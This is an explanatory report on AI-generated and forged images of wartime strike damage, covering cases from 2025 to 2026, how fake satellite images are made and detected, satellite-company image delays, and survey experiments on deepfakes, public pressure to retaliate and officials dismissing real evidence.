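China also had an interest in the air battle, because Pakistan flew Chinese fighters. In its November 2025 annual report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, cited French intelligence as saying that China had used fake social media accounts to spread images of debris from aircraft that Chinese weapons had supposedly destroyed. Some of the images were AI-generated and others came from video games. The commission said China wanted to hurt sales of the Rafale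 and help those of a Chinese jet. China rejected the charge. Both the commission and France, which sells the Rafale, have reasons to think badly of China here.

If the finding is right, China faked battle damage in a war between other states, much as a provocateur would, but did so to sell its aircraft. The forged wreckage could serve that purpose even after the war ended, as long as people believed it was real. Models of provocation leave out weapons sellers as a source of forged damage. Such sellers are less worrying than provocateurs because they gain nothing if the fighting resumes.

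### The drones at Putin's residence

On 29 December 2025 Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that Ukraine had sent 91 drones against a residence of President Putin in the Novgorod region, northwest of Moscow, and that Russia had shot them all down. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, called the claim a fabrication. He had met Trump in Florida on 28 December to discuss a peace plan. Lavrov said that Russia would stay in the talks but review its position.

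The claim was about an attack rather than the damage it did, so it was either a false alarm or an invention. Russia supplied little evidence at first. Two days later it released a video of a wrecked drone in the snow, which could have come from almost anywhere.

Trump said at first that he was very angry about the attack, which Putin had told him about by telephone. On 31 December The Wall Street Journal reported that the CIA had concluded that Ukraine was not targeting the residence. On 4 January Trump said that he did not believe the strike had happened. One call to a general had been enough to correct the claim about the carrier, but this claim came from a foreign president and concerned a place in Russia, and correcting it took six days and required a CIA assessment.

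The talks survived, but on the night of 8 January Russia fired an Oreshnik, a ballistic missile that can carry nuclear warheads, at western Ukraine. The Russian defence ministry called this a response to the attack on the residence. The American president had already said that he didn't believe the attack had happened. Russia had been bombing Ukraine for almost four years and had used the missile before, so it hardly needed this reason. If Russian leaders knew that the claim was false, they escalated deliberately and used it as an excuse. If Putin's own officers had misread the path of drones flying to another target and told him that he was the target, the case would be closer to the Gulf of Tonkin. The public evidence favours the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second.

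### From views to decisions

Researchers have measured the reach of these claims in some detail but have hardly measured their effect on governments. The figures for reach are also less informative than they look. The billion views that ISD found could mean that 200 million people saw five posts each, or that 10 million saw a hundred. They cover everything the two networks posted, including the bigger network's most popular post, a list of countries whose ships could pass through the Strait of Hormuz. An AI-generated video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv, labelled as such, drew more than 11 million views. ISD thinks the networks were trying to amuse people more than to deceive them.

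View counts also don't show how people reacted to a picture. After the American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, posts from Iranian accounts drew an estimated 224 million views but only about 126,000 responses such as likes and replies, according to CSIS's *Tapping into America's Distaste for Forever Wars*. That is roughly one response for every 1,800 views. In March 2026 Cyabra followed 47 accounts that posted invented military funerals and weeping American soldiers, and reported more than 40 million views. Cyabra's *How Iran Uses AI-Generated Content to Manufacture the Illusion* (2026) argues that the posts were meant to turn Americans against the war. But a viewer who believed the funerals were real might instead have wanted revenge, and the view count would be the same.

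The course of the war also doesn't show whether fabricated damage contributed to escalation. In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a memorandum meant to end the war, but by 9 November the talks had stalled and the two countries were still exchanging strikes, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). The war had drawn in the Gulf states, and fighting had intensified in Yemen. Real missiles, a naval blockade and the killing of Iran's supreme leader are enough to explain all of this, so a small additional effect from fabricated damage would be undetectable.

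The absence of a known case is some evidence that such fakes seldom cause escalation. If each of the 110 fakes that The New York Times found had an independent 3% chance of causing an escalation that outsiders would hear about, the chance of hearing about none would be under 4%. The true figure is therefore probably lower than 3%. But if outsiders learn of only one such escalation in ten, a 30% chance of escalation per fake would fit the record just as well. Hardly anyone would believe a figure that high, especially for pictures of protesting soldiers, but the public record of this war can't rule it out, and the documents that might are in government archives.

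## How fake strike images are made, detected and checked

President Trump could call a general to find out whether the USS Abraham Lincoln was on fire. Someone who sees a picture of a burning foreign base usually has no one to ask, and has to examine the picture or wait for a better one. Which checks will work depends partly on how the forger made the picture.

### Inventing a scene and altering a real one

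A forger can use an image generator to create a whole scene from a written description, or alter part of a real satellite image. An invented scene may look convincing, but its roads and coastline probably won't match the place in the caption. An altered image keeps the real roads and coastline, so the forger only has to fake the damage. The Tehran Times picture of the base in Bahrain was made this way.

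Satellite images of invented scenes used to be poor. *Using Game Engines and Machine Learning to Create Synthetic Satellite Imagery* (Hoster, Al-Sayed and colleagues, 2024) describes making artificial pictures of a nuclear power plant for an arms control exercise. The researchers built the plant in a video game engine and used an AI model to make it look real. When they relied heavily on a text description of the plant in autumn or winter, the model drew the background as if seen from near the ground, because it had been trained on few satellite images. Streets were too simple and some shadows were inconsistent. Newer generators do better, and a forger who starts from a real image avoids most of these problems.

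Meier (2025), in *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces*, a report for the Swiss defence procurement agency, points out that with AI image generators a forger no longer has to reuse old pictures and can produce new ones in very large numbers. Meier concludes that the technology favours the attacker in a propaganda contest.

Fake satellite images are also harder for most people to spot than a hand with six fingers, because few know what a radar dome looks like from space, let alone a damaged one. Satellite images also show less detail. At half a metre per pixel, a car is about nine pixels long. At three metres per pixel, it is only one or two pixels long, and a blurred smudge could be a wreck, a shadow or nothing. Someone checking a face can look at the skin or the way the eyes blink. For satellite images, *Deepfake Geography* (Yerzhanuly, 2025) lists the signs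 of forgery as repeated patches of terrain, abrupt transitions and shadows that don't match, which an untrained viewer is unlikely to look for.

### Google Earth's one-day experiment

On 30 July 2026 Google added an image generator to Google Earth, its free atlas of satellite and aerial pictures. Users could zoom in on a real place, type what they wanted to see there and get an altered picture. Google intended it for planning concepts and historical reconstructions, according to Fortune (2026).

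Google's AI satellite image editor alarmed investigators, who rely on Google Earth to check other people's pictures. NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026) reports that the researcher Henk van Ess asked the tool for images including a nuclear plant in Iran and a hospital in Gaza with a bomb crater, and that it refused none of the requests. NPR's reporters easily made a picture of Iran's Kharg Island on fire. For Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026), a reporter made images of missile sites in Iran and a cratered American air base.

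Google said that it blocked harmful topics, that every generated image carried a hidden watermark, and that other Google Earth users would not see the images. The last assurance was of little use because people shared screenshots, which Google cited as its reason for withdrawing the tool on 31 July. People had less than a day to use it (Bonifacic, 2026, *Google rolls back the needless AI generation tools*).

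The episode probably changed how people think about satellite images more than it changed what forgers can do. Jake Godin of the investigative group Bellingcat told NPR that satellite imagery had been "kind of a safe bet" because it was hard to fake. Withdrawing the tool made forgery less convenient but not much harder. Godin noted that whoever faked the Bahrain picture in March appeared to have combined a Google Earth image with Google's AI, months before Google offered the two together.

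The critics disagreed about the likely harm. An account on X that follows open-source intelligence called the damage to the credibility of satellite images "immediate" and "catastrophic". The Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026) describes using the tool to put a fake Russian missile silo beside a real one, but does not expect such images on their own to start wars or influence targeting. It is more concerned about panic, sudden swings in public opinion and officials who dismiss real evidence as fake.

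### What each check can miss

An investigator can compare a suspect picture with earlier images of the same place, which is how fact-checkers exposed the Bahrain fake. This works well against forgers who alter public images, but less well against those who have private ones. It also depends on the older image being genuine. The Federation of American Scientists once bought a picture of a Dutch air base from a company and found it had been doctored. Its article suggests that a government could have mapping companies alter images of a secret site until it no longer looks suspicious, which would draw less attention than blurring it. This could fool journalists who use the public maps as a reference, though not another country's intelligence service.

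Geolocation means matching the landmarks in a picture to a known place. It works against recycled footage and invented scenes, because their landmarks don't match the place named in the caption. It doesn't detect a crater painted onto a real picture of the right base, because every landmark will match. Geolocation is also difficult at sea, where there are few landmarks.

Some companies hide a watermark in the images their software generates. Google's version, SynthID, is invisible to people but can be detected by Google's software. Tuquero (2026), in *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation*, explains that anyone can upload an image to Google's Gemini chatbot and ask whether it contains the watermark. If it does, Google's AI almost certainly made or edited the image. If it doesn't, the image may still be fake, made with another company's software or by hand. The Federation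 of American Scientists adds that researchers quickly showed that the check was less dependable than Google had implied, and that casual viewers won't bother with it. The watermark can also cast doubt on real damage, because a genuine photograph of a burning radar may carry it if someone sharpened the photograph with an AI tool.

Provenance data, the record of an image's origin and changes, is most reliable when the camera or the satellite company signs the file with a secret cryptographic key and editing software adds a signed entry for each change. Anyone who alters the picture without the key invalidates the signature. But taking a screenshot removes the record, as do many social media uploads, so a picture without one may still be genuine. The record also can't show that a caption is true. If someone presents a signed photograph of a 2015 fire as a 2026 air strike, the signature is still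 valid. A satellite operator under a government's control could also sign a fake.

A second satellite pass is the most useful check because it can show whether the missile hit the site. The other checks only help establish whether a particular picture is authentic. A new picture of an undamaged radar resolves both questions, if people trust whoever took it. The main obstacles are clouds, darkness and delay. Radar satellites can see through cloud and at night, but their images are harder for the public to read. Soldiers may also have cleared the debris or put up a decoy by the time the satellite arrives.

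### How well automated detectors do

Automated detectors are programs that learn to separate real images from fake ones using many examples of each. They can score very well on satellite images. Yerzhanuly trained two kinds of detector on most of a collection of 138,064 images and tested them on the rest. A vision transformer, which relates distant parts of an image to each other, was right 95% of the time, compared with 87% for an older kind of network that is better at detecting local flaws.

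But the fakes in that test came from the same generators as the fakes in the training set, and those generators were old, whereas a forger in a war can choose a new one. Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026), in *GDD*, tried to measure how much this matters. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, they assembled 18,410 images, including real ones from six sources, wholly synthetic ones from eight generators, and real pictures that they had altered. They trained five detectors on part of the collection and gave each three tests. The first used familiar generators and familiar sources of real images, the second used new generators, and the third and hardest used both new generators and new sources of real images.

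| Detector | Accuracy, all familiar | Accuracy, new generators | Accuracy, new generators and real sources | Real images labelled fake in the hardest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 99% | 89% | 81% | 18% |
| DINOv3-sup | 99% | 85% | 82% | 7% |
| Co-SPY | 95% | 86% | 69% | 46% |
| SimLBR | 94% | 85% | 79% | 21% |
| UnivFD | 65% | 63% | 70% | 32% |

The last column matters in a crisis because a detector that labels a genuine picture fake gives a government a plausible reason to dismiss it. The errors also varied by image source and scene. Co-SPY labelled 272 of 333 genuine images from one source as fake. The hardest genuine images for detectors to classify included cloudy scenes, low-contrast pictures and landscapes without buildings or trees. Yerzhanuly similarly found that the older network sometimes mistook real deserts and cloudy seas for fakes, which is a problem for anyone checking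 pictures from the Gulf.

The detectors were weakest on roughly the kind of picture that a forger of strike damage would want. In the hardest test, DINOv3-sup caught 97% of the fakes from Stable Diffusion, a general-purpose generator, but only 30% of those from RSPaint, which redraws real satellite images. Even in the familiar test, most of the hardest fakes came from a model that simulates disaster damage to buildings.

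Suppose half of the strike pictures in circulation are fake, and DINOv3-sup performs as it did in the hardest test, where it caught 72% of fakes and wrongly flagged 7% of real images. If it flags a picture, the chance that the picture is fake rises from 50% to 91%. If it doesn't, the chance falls to 23%. But if all the fakes are like RSPaint's, the chance only falls to 43% when the detector doesn't flag a picture. In that case, a journalist's report that "a detector found no sign of AI" gives readers almost no evidence that the picture is real.

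Training detectors on more images doesn't necessarily help. *SimLBR* (2026) describes RSFake-1M as containing 500,000 fakes from ten satellite-image generators and as many real pictures. After Arndt and colleagues trained the five detectors on it, the detectors scored between 88% and 98% on more images from that collection, but between 47% and 72% on the Oak Ridge images, where guessing would score 50%. Detectors trained on either of the two collections Yerzhanuly used scored between 45% and 77%. Training on the much smaller but more varied Oak Ridge collection gave better, though still far from perfect, results on images from other collections.

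Compression makes fake images harder to detect. In *SimLBR*'s comparison, an older detector's accuracy fell from 71% to 64% after the mildest compression and to 60% after the heaviest. Pictures on social media have usually been compressed at least once, and often several times.

Other programs try to mark which part of a picture someone has changed. The Oak Ridge researchers scored one such program, TruFor, on a scale where 1 means it marked exactly the right pixels. After training on an older collection, it scored 0.95 on similar images but 0.27 on the Oak Ridge images. Training it on the Oak Ridge images raised the lower score to 0.80. Such programs could be more useful than those that only judge a picture real or fake, because an analyst can check whether the marked area covers the supposed crater.

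### Asking people and asking chatbots

People do not reliably make up for the detectors' failures. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) reports a test in which 165 people sorted real pictures from generated ones chosen to be difficult. They were right 54% of the time and took about seven seconds over each picture, which is probably longer than most people spend on a post.

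Professionals are better at telling real images from AI-generated ones. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) tested 32 US government intelligence analysts with no time limit. The analysts were right 72% of the time, and a half-hour lesson raised this by 9 percentage points. Earlier training for the general public had mostly made people more suspicious of all images, but the analysts improved mainly at recognising real images as real. This is encouraging because the liar's dividend depends on people doubting real images, although the size of the gain is uncertain with so few analysts. The pictures all showed people, and much of the lesson was about hands, teeth and faces, so satellite images would need a different lesson.

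Many people ask a chatbot whether a war picture is real. Asking Gemini to look for a SynthID watermark is reasonable because the software searches for a specific signal, but asking for a general opinion is riskier. The open-source analyst Tal Hagin told Tuquero that a chatbot's accuracy depends on how good and how recent its data is, and on the wording of the question. He advises people to check the sources it cites. This is an experienced analyst's judgement and not a measured error rate, but it is especially plausible for the first hours after a strike, when a chatbot that searches the web may find little except posts repeating the claim. Its answer will then wrongly look like independent confirmation.

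### When the satellite companies held back

In peacetime, a newsroom could often settle a disputed claim about a base by buying a new satellite image. Planet Labs' high-resolution images usually became available within a few hours, according to Al-Monitor (2026). In March 2026 the company delayed images of the Gulf, first by four days and then by two weeks. According to Columbia Journalism Review, the longer delay also covered all of Iran and nearby allied bases. Al-Monitor reported that Vantor, the other big American supplier, was also delaying or blocking images of the region.

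Planet told Payload, a space industry publication, that the two-week delay was its own decision and no government had requested it. According to The Jerusalem Post, though, the indefinite hold in April followed a voluntary American request. The Wire (2026) reports that Planet applied the new policy retroactively from 9 March and called it "managed access". In July the trade publication SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) announced that Planet was restoring its Middle East images. But on 30 November Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) reported that suppliers were holding back images of the war at Washington's request.

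Planet wanted to keep Iran from using the company's pictures to target allied soldiers and civilians. A fresh image can show an attacker where aircraft are parked and which buildings its last salvo missed, helping it assess damage and aim better at no cost.

The strength of this case depends on what Iran could see without Planet. Iranian media released satellite images of American bases, which shows that Iran had at least one other source. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site summarising a report in The Economist, mentions the Chinese suppliers Jilin-1 and Siwei, as well as Airbus, which published images of American bases in the Gulf as late as 9 March. But an enemy that already has some images still benefits from getting more of them and getting them sooner.

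The case against the limits is that they also denied images to everyone else. GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026), from a network of investigative journalists, discusses the restrictions alongside the American strike on the school in Minab. Outsiders need images to establish who is responsible for such a strike, and the US government, which carried it out, had also asked for the restrictions. The restrictions helped forgers too, because nobody could quickly publish a real image to contradict a fake one.

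Sam Lair, the analyst who later studied the damaged radar in Qatar, said the problem was "cadence and revisit rate rather than quality". The revisit rate is how often satellites photograph the same place. If a satellite passes over a base once a day and clouds hide the base on 30% of passes, the average wait for a clear picture after a strike at a random moment is about 22 hours. With a pass every three days, the wait is about 67 hours. A sharper camera doesn't shorten either wait. Hoster and colleagues noted in 2024 that some groups of satellites could return to a site about every 20 minutes, but this doesn't help a newsroom much if the satellites' owner won't sell the pictures.

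Extending Planet's delay from four days to two weeks did little more to help forgers win early arguments about a strike. People argue most in the first three days, when the original delay already kept Planet's pictures from being used. The extension did more to slow later investigations and to keep Iran from seeing lasting damage. Four days would already have given most of the protection against the targeting of aircraft and mobile launchers, which can move within hours.

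### Who can check what, and how soon

The estimates below assume that a picture shows heavy damage at a military base and that nobody has cut communications.

| Who is checking | Within an hour | Within a day | Within a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major power | Call its own base, or look for signs of a missile launch abroad | Photograph most sites, at home or abroad | Estimate whether the target still functions, with some disagreement |
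| Small state | Call its own base, or ask an ally about a foreign one | Buy images if suppliers will sell them | Inspect damage at home, but still rely on others for damage abroad |
| Newsroom | Search for older copies, look for a watermark, compare old satellite images | Match witnesses' videos to the place | Compare new satellite images and consult experts, unless there is a blackout |
| Citizen | Search for older copies or look for a watermark | Read a fact-check, if there is one | Read investigations by journalists |

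How quickly a state can check a strike image depends most on whether the image shows its own base or somebody else's. A small state can check on its own barracks nearly as fast as the United States can check on one of its own. It has more difficulty when the image shows an ally's airfield, because its best source may be the ally itself. Jordan had this problem in 1967. Major powers are also slower to check claims about events abroad. Trump took six days to reject Russia's claim about drones at Putin's residence.

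A fake can still do harm when the victim owns the site it shows. In December 2025, after a minor earthquake in England, somebody posted an AI-generated picture of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster. Kamali and colleagues recount that Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped trains until it could inspect the bridge, which delayed 32 services. That was the right decision, since a short delay does far less harm than a train on a broken bridge. A government that sees a picture of a wrecked radar could also take simple precautions while it checks, but unlike stopping trains, putting bombers on alert may frighten the other side.

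### Proposals for checking faster

A government that is falsely said to have lost a radar could publish a dated picture of the intact radar within hours. This would help its own citizens, who otherwise see only the forgery. But the enemy would also learn that the missile missed, and may learn how good the government's cameras are. As with the American denials in 2026, the government's silence on other days would confirm the enemy's hits.

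A government could limit that leak by deciding beforehand which claims to answer. It might promise pictures only when someone alleges a sunk warship, mass deaths or an attack on a nuclear site. It could then stay silent about a claimed hit on a hangar without revealing anything. Silence about a warship would still be revealing, but a state can rarely hide the loss of a warship for long.

Official pictures also come from an interested party, and when fakes are common a rival has reason to doubt even a real one. Confirmation from a satellite company would carry more weight. If a forged picture circulates under the company's name, the company could search its archive and say whether it took the picture, without publishing any images or revealing anything about the base. Forgers would presumably respond by leaving the company's name off, but an unattributed satellite image ought to persuade fewer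 people.

Rivals could go further and check claims together. The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 set a precedent by letting members fly unarmed observation planes over each other's territory with officials from both countries aboard. But each flight needed at least 72 hours' notice, and the United States and Russia have both left the treaty. A neutral satellite operator that sent the same pictures to both governments at once would be quicker, but it would also give the attacker an excellent damage assessment. States at war are unlikely to accept this, except perhaps for sites such as hospitals and nuclear plants, where both may want to show that they did no damage. Joint inspection is more plausible after a ceasefire, but even then India and Pakistan have not managed it for the aircraft they each claim to have shot down in 2025. Rivals could at least rehearse joint checks. Hoster and colleagues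 made their artificial power plant for such exercises, in which players study simulated images and try to work out whether a country is keeping an agreement.

Existing hotlines need no new technology or treaty. American and Russian officers used one before and after the strikes on Syria in 2018, and the Indian and Pakistani armies have one between their operations chiefs. In the provocation models, each government has to know that the other knows a video is fake. A hotline call can establish this, unlike a fact-check on a website. One officer can say that the barracks is intact and no reprisal is coming, and the other can reply that they never believed the video.

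A government planning a reprisal would say the same thing, so a call is most persuasive when it includes something the other side can verify, such as a promise to keep certain bombers on the ground. How persuasive it is also depends on whether the person at the other end knows the facts.

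## Survey experiments on public pressure to retaliate

A hotline call may convince two governments that a video of a burning barracks is fake, but citizens who don't hear the call may still believe the video. If enough of them do, a leader may face demands for revenge despite knowing that nobody died.

Public pressure can push a leader to retaliate over a fake damage claim only if people believe the claim and want retaliation because of it. The leader also has to expect to lose support by holding back, and the pressure has to outlast any correction. Political scientists and psychologists have run experiments on each of these steps, but hardly any of them used a picture of a strike. The experiments usually give randomly chosen groups different versions of a story or video and compare their answers.

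### Whether people believe fabricated pictures

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, made their own fake videos so that no participant could have seen them before. In one, a fictional local official called John Carter seems to admit in a bar that he took a bribe. Some Americans watched an actor make this confession, and others watched the same scene with another man's face on the actor's body. A control group watched a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the incriminating words.

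Of the 37 people who saw the fake without a warning, 86% judged Carter guilty because of it. The real video persuaded 90% of the 39 who saw it, and the version with the slot machine persuaded 10%. A second fake, which AI software generated from scratch, showed a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat. Among British participants, it was about as persuasive as the real version (88% compared with 83%).

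These groups were small, and participants knew nothing about Carter except what the researchers told them. People looking at a satellite picture of a foreign base likewise have little other information. But citizens at war have loyalties, and their government may deny the damage, and either could change how they react.

Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, tested 2,085 people and found that fake videos of a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal substantially harmed a politician's reputation, while text-only fakes did not. If the same is true of strikes, generated footage of dead soldiers would stir people more than a false death toll announced on state television.

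Fakes can also affect opinions of people viewers already know. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a 2021 experiment on more than 3,000 American and Dutch adults. In the American fake, Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the Capitol rioters, which contradicted what she was known for. The fakes still damaged the politicians' reputations, but most of the harm faded within a week. Much of the public's anger may therefore pass if a government can wait a week before responding, but this doesn't help a government that must decide by the next morning.

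A fake can affect people even if they don't find it fully credible. In *Beyond Credibility*, Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler showed 802 people a deepfake, a crudely edited video or a real video in a false context, all with the same false message about the same politician. They argue that researchers who ask only whether a video seems credible overlook the false beliefs and attitude changes it can cause. Someone might doubt a picture of a burning carrier and still conclude from it that Iran had hit something.

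All these fakes showed people talking. Evidence about beliefs in an actual war comes mostly from surveys. *Seeing is disbelieving* (Silverman, Kaltenthaler and Dagher, 2021) combined a survey of Iraqis with records of air strikes by the American-led coalition against the Islamic State. It found that Iraqis who lived closer to the strikes were better at recognizing false stories about the strikes. People near the fighting can see what happened, and their safety depends on judging it correctly.

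Silverman found a similar pattern in Pakistan (*Understanding the appeal and limits of misinformation in war*, Cambridge Blog, 2024). Many Pakistanis wrongly believed that American drone strikes overwhelmingly killed civilians, but people in the areas under attack largely did not. Syrian refugees who had seen more of their country's war were also more confident that they could tell true rumours from false ones.

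This evidence is weaker than an experiment. The Iraqi and Pakistani findings are correlations between survey responses and strike locations, and the Syrians were judging their own ability, as noted in a Lawfare review of Silverman's book. People who live near air strikes may also differ from other citizens in ways that affect what they believe, such as how much they hate the armed group under attack.

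If living near a base does protect people from believing fake damage claims, it protects very few of those who could demand retaliation. Suppose that 50,000 people in a country of 50 million live near enough to a base to see that it is intact. Even if none of them believes a fake, their doubts change national opinion by at most a tenth of a percentage point. They could influence more people by posting their own photographs, but strangers may dismiss those as fake too, and Gulf governments arrested people for sharing such pictures in 2026. When a base is abroad, like the American bases that Iran hit, hardly any of the voters who might want revenge live near it.

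### Damage, deaths and the demand for retaliation

Someone who believes an enemy has wrecked a radar may not want to go to war over it. In *Assessing the public's threshold for war over cybersecurity*, Kreps tested how Americans would respond to cyberattacks with different consequences. Support for retaliatory air strikes was much higher when the attacks killed Americans than when they did only economic damage. Agreement between both political parties on who was responsible also raised support, by a smaller amount but for a wider range of responses.

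A fake that shows dead soldiers is therefore probably more dangerous than one that shows broken equipment, even expensive equipment. Most of the strike images from the 2026 war showed buildings, ships and radars. By this reasoning, they were less likely to make Americans want revenge than the invented military funerals were.

The finding about the parties suggests that public pressure to retaliate may be weaker when a president calls a video of an attack fake. The president's supporters will probably believe this more readily than opponents will, so the parties may disagree about whether an attack took place. A disputed attack should produce less support for retaliation than one both parties accept. This is an inference, because Kreps tested disagreement about who attacked, not about whether anyone did.

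Experiments like this one also present the attack as a fact, so it is hard to know how people respond to deaths they are unsure about. Suppose, hypothetically, that confirmed deaths raise support for air strikes by 30 points, and that a viewer thinks a video of the deaths is 30% likely to be genuine. If support rises in proportion to belief, the video adds nine points. If people wait for confirmation, it adds nothing, and if the possibility of deaths is enough to enrage them, it might add almost 30.

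### What a leader pays for holding back

Audience costs are the domestic political damage a leader suffers for making a threat and then backing down. James Fearon's 1994 article *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* models a crisis in which two leaders escalate in public until one backs down or both are committed to war. Each step makes backing down more damaging, so a leader who keeps going is probably willing to fight, and the other side can learn this without a battle. But the prospect of that damage can also keep a leader who would rather stop from doing so.

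A fake can put a leader in this position even when no attack has occurred. Suppose a president promises to retaliate if Iran hits another American barracks, and a forged video then shows one burning. The president knows the barracks is intact, but citizens who believe the video will think that Iran attacked it and, if the president does not retaliate, that the president is backing down.

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) provided the first direct evidence of audience costs, the public disapproval leaders face when they make a threat and don't carry it out. Tomz asked more than 1,000 American adults about an imaginary crisis in which one country invades another. Some read that the president had stayed out from the start, and others that the president had threatened to use force and then done nothing. The invader won either way, but disapproval of the president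 was about 16 percentage points higher when he had made a threat.

Tomz also found that leaders lose more public approval for backing down after greater escalation. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, interpret this result more narrowly: presidents lost more approval when they backed down after fighting had begun, but there was no sign that a display of force beforehand increased the loss. If they are right, a leader who backs down faces the most pressure once a war has started, which is also when fake strike images are most common.

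Part of the 16 points may come from people who disapprove of a president for threatening force at all, whether or not the threat is carried out. Kertzer and Brutger (2016) separated this punishment for belligerence from the punishment for inconsistency. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of people approve of a president who stays out, 50% of one who threatens force and uses it, and 40% of one who threatens force and backs down. The total audience cost is 20 points, of which 10 are for making the threat and 10 are for failing to carry it out.

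According to PoliSciData's summary, *Two Types of Audience Costs?*, the balance depends heavily on the leader's constituency. A leader with hawkish supporters will lose more of them by ignoring a fake than a leader whose supporters dislike the use of force. The second leader might even lose support by retaliating. A forger who wants to provoke retaliation would presumably do better to target a government with hawkish supporters.

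The public's dislike of inconsistency can also help a leader hold back. *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* argues that if people punish leaders for breaking their word, they should also punish a leader who promises to stay out of a conflict and then joins it. This gives a government another reason to announce in advance that it will respond only to confirmed strikes, because retaliating before confirmation would then break a promise.

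Leaders can also reduce public disapproval of backing down by giving a good reason for it. In *Can China Back Down?* (2018), Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston asked Chinese citizens about a crisis with Japan over disputed islands. Some justifications, such as an appeal to China's peaceful identity or to mediation by the United Nations, reduced disapproval. Saying that the attack never happened should be a stronger justification than either, but it can reduce disapproval only among people who believe it.

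Audience costs may matter less in real crises than in surveys. Snyder and Borghard argue there is very little evidence of them outside simulations. They say leaders usually avoid threats clear enough to trap them, and citizens care more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches an earlier speech. This makes the trap in the barracks example less likely. But they also think people care about national honour whether or not their leader has made a threat, so a fake could put pressure on a leader who hasn't made one.

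### Whether a correction removes the effect

Clark and Lewandowsky mainly studied what happens when people learn a video is fake. Before the video, some participants read a general reminder that deepfakes exist, and others read a warning that this particular video was a deepfake. The table shows how many judged the person guilty because of what they saw.

| Video | No warning | General reminder | Warning about this video |
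|---|---|---|---|
| Fake confession to bribery | 86% | 63% | 47% |
| Real confession to bribery | 90% | 82% | 66% |
| Fake confession to eating meat | 88% | Not tested | 56% |
| Real confession to eating meat | 83% | Not tested | 79% |

The warning removed about half of the fake bribery video's effect, measured against the control group, 10% of whom thought Carter guilty. Some people didn't believe the warning, but that explains only part of the remaining effect. In the first of the three experiments, 52 of the people who received the warning said they thought the video was a deepfake, but more than half of those 52 still relied on it to judge Carter guilty.

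The participants may have been less irrational than this sounds, because Carter is fictional and a reader might reasonably treat a fake confession as a hint about the plot. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that the fictional setting may have affected the result. A citizen who learns that a video of a burning barracks is fake has less reason to treat it as a clue to what happened.

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in a larger study, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, which included two experiments with 1,250 British adults each. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a video of a fake witness accusing a local politician of being the driver. A deepfake warning made viewers less sure of his guilt, but they remained surer than people who had never seen the video.

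In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. Together, the warning and the fraud convictions reduced the video's effect by only about half, compared with the respected doctor and no warning.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that people want a complete account of an event. A warning that an accusation is fake leaves a gap in that account, so people keep using the accusation to fill it. They did not test this explanation, but if it is correct, a dated photograph of the intact barracks might counter a fake strike video better than a warning label, because the photograph would also show people what happened at the base.

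Corrections also seem to change beliefs more easily than feelings. In the experiment with the fake Pelosi video, fact-checks reduced belief in the fake but did not restore the politicians' reputations. Dan found that fact-checks by journalists reduced the harm to reputations, so the evidence is mixed. If anger at an enemy can outlast a correction as dislike of a politician can, some people may accept that the barracks never burned and still want to retaliate against the country they had blamed.

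Warnings are likely to work less well in a war than in these experiments. Spearing and colleagues showed their warning alone on the screen for at least five seconds before the video began. Wartime fact-checks usually arrive after people have seen the fake, and many people never see the fact-check. General reminders also weaken true evidence. The reminder that deepfakes exist made participants less sure of Carter's guilt even when the video was real, although it did not make them more likely to call the video fake. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend against using such reminders.

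### When officials call true evidence fake

A politician can exploit these doubts by calling a true report fake. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) describes five experiments that tested this with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched reports of a scandal and then saw how the politician responded. Some politicians said nobody could tell what was true any more, while others blamed political opponents for the story to rally their supporters.

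Politicians who falsely dismissed a scandal as "fake news" kept more support than those who apologized or stayed silent. According to Williamson's summary of the study, *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*, these denials worked on voters from different parties but worked less well when there was video of the scandal. A fact-check could also eliminate the benefit.

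It is unclear whether video still protects against denials. Schiff and colleagues ran their experiments before convincing AI video was common, and The Cipher Brief's *When Deepfakes Become Doctrine*, an opinion article, speculates that denials may now work against video too. Clark and Lewandowsky's results partly support both views. When they falsely labelled the real bribery confession a deepfake, the share of participants who judged Carter guilty because of it fell from 90% to 66%. The same label on the real confession to eating meat made no statistically significant difference, and most participants still believed the video in both cases.

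Schiff and colleagues studied politicians trying to escape blame, as a government might after its missile hits a school. If calling real damage fake works as well for a president who wants to avoid retaliating, this "liar's dividend" could make restraint easier. But when an attack hits the country's own soldiers, their families and commanders who were there could dispute the leader's denial, so the advantage may not last.

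People other than officials also discredit authentic pictures. According to The Cipher Brief, in March 2026 someone made coloured heatmaps that looked like the output of forensic software and used them to claim that press photographs of a strike in eastern Tehran were AI-generated. Experts found that the heatmaps made no sense. In another case, an invented research institute analysed a screenshot of an Instagram post instead of the original New York Times photograph, which made its result worthless. Its false conclusion drew more than 600,000 views.

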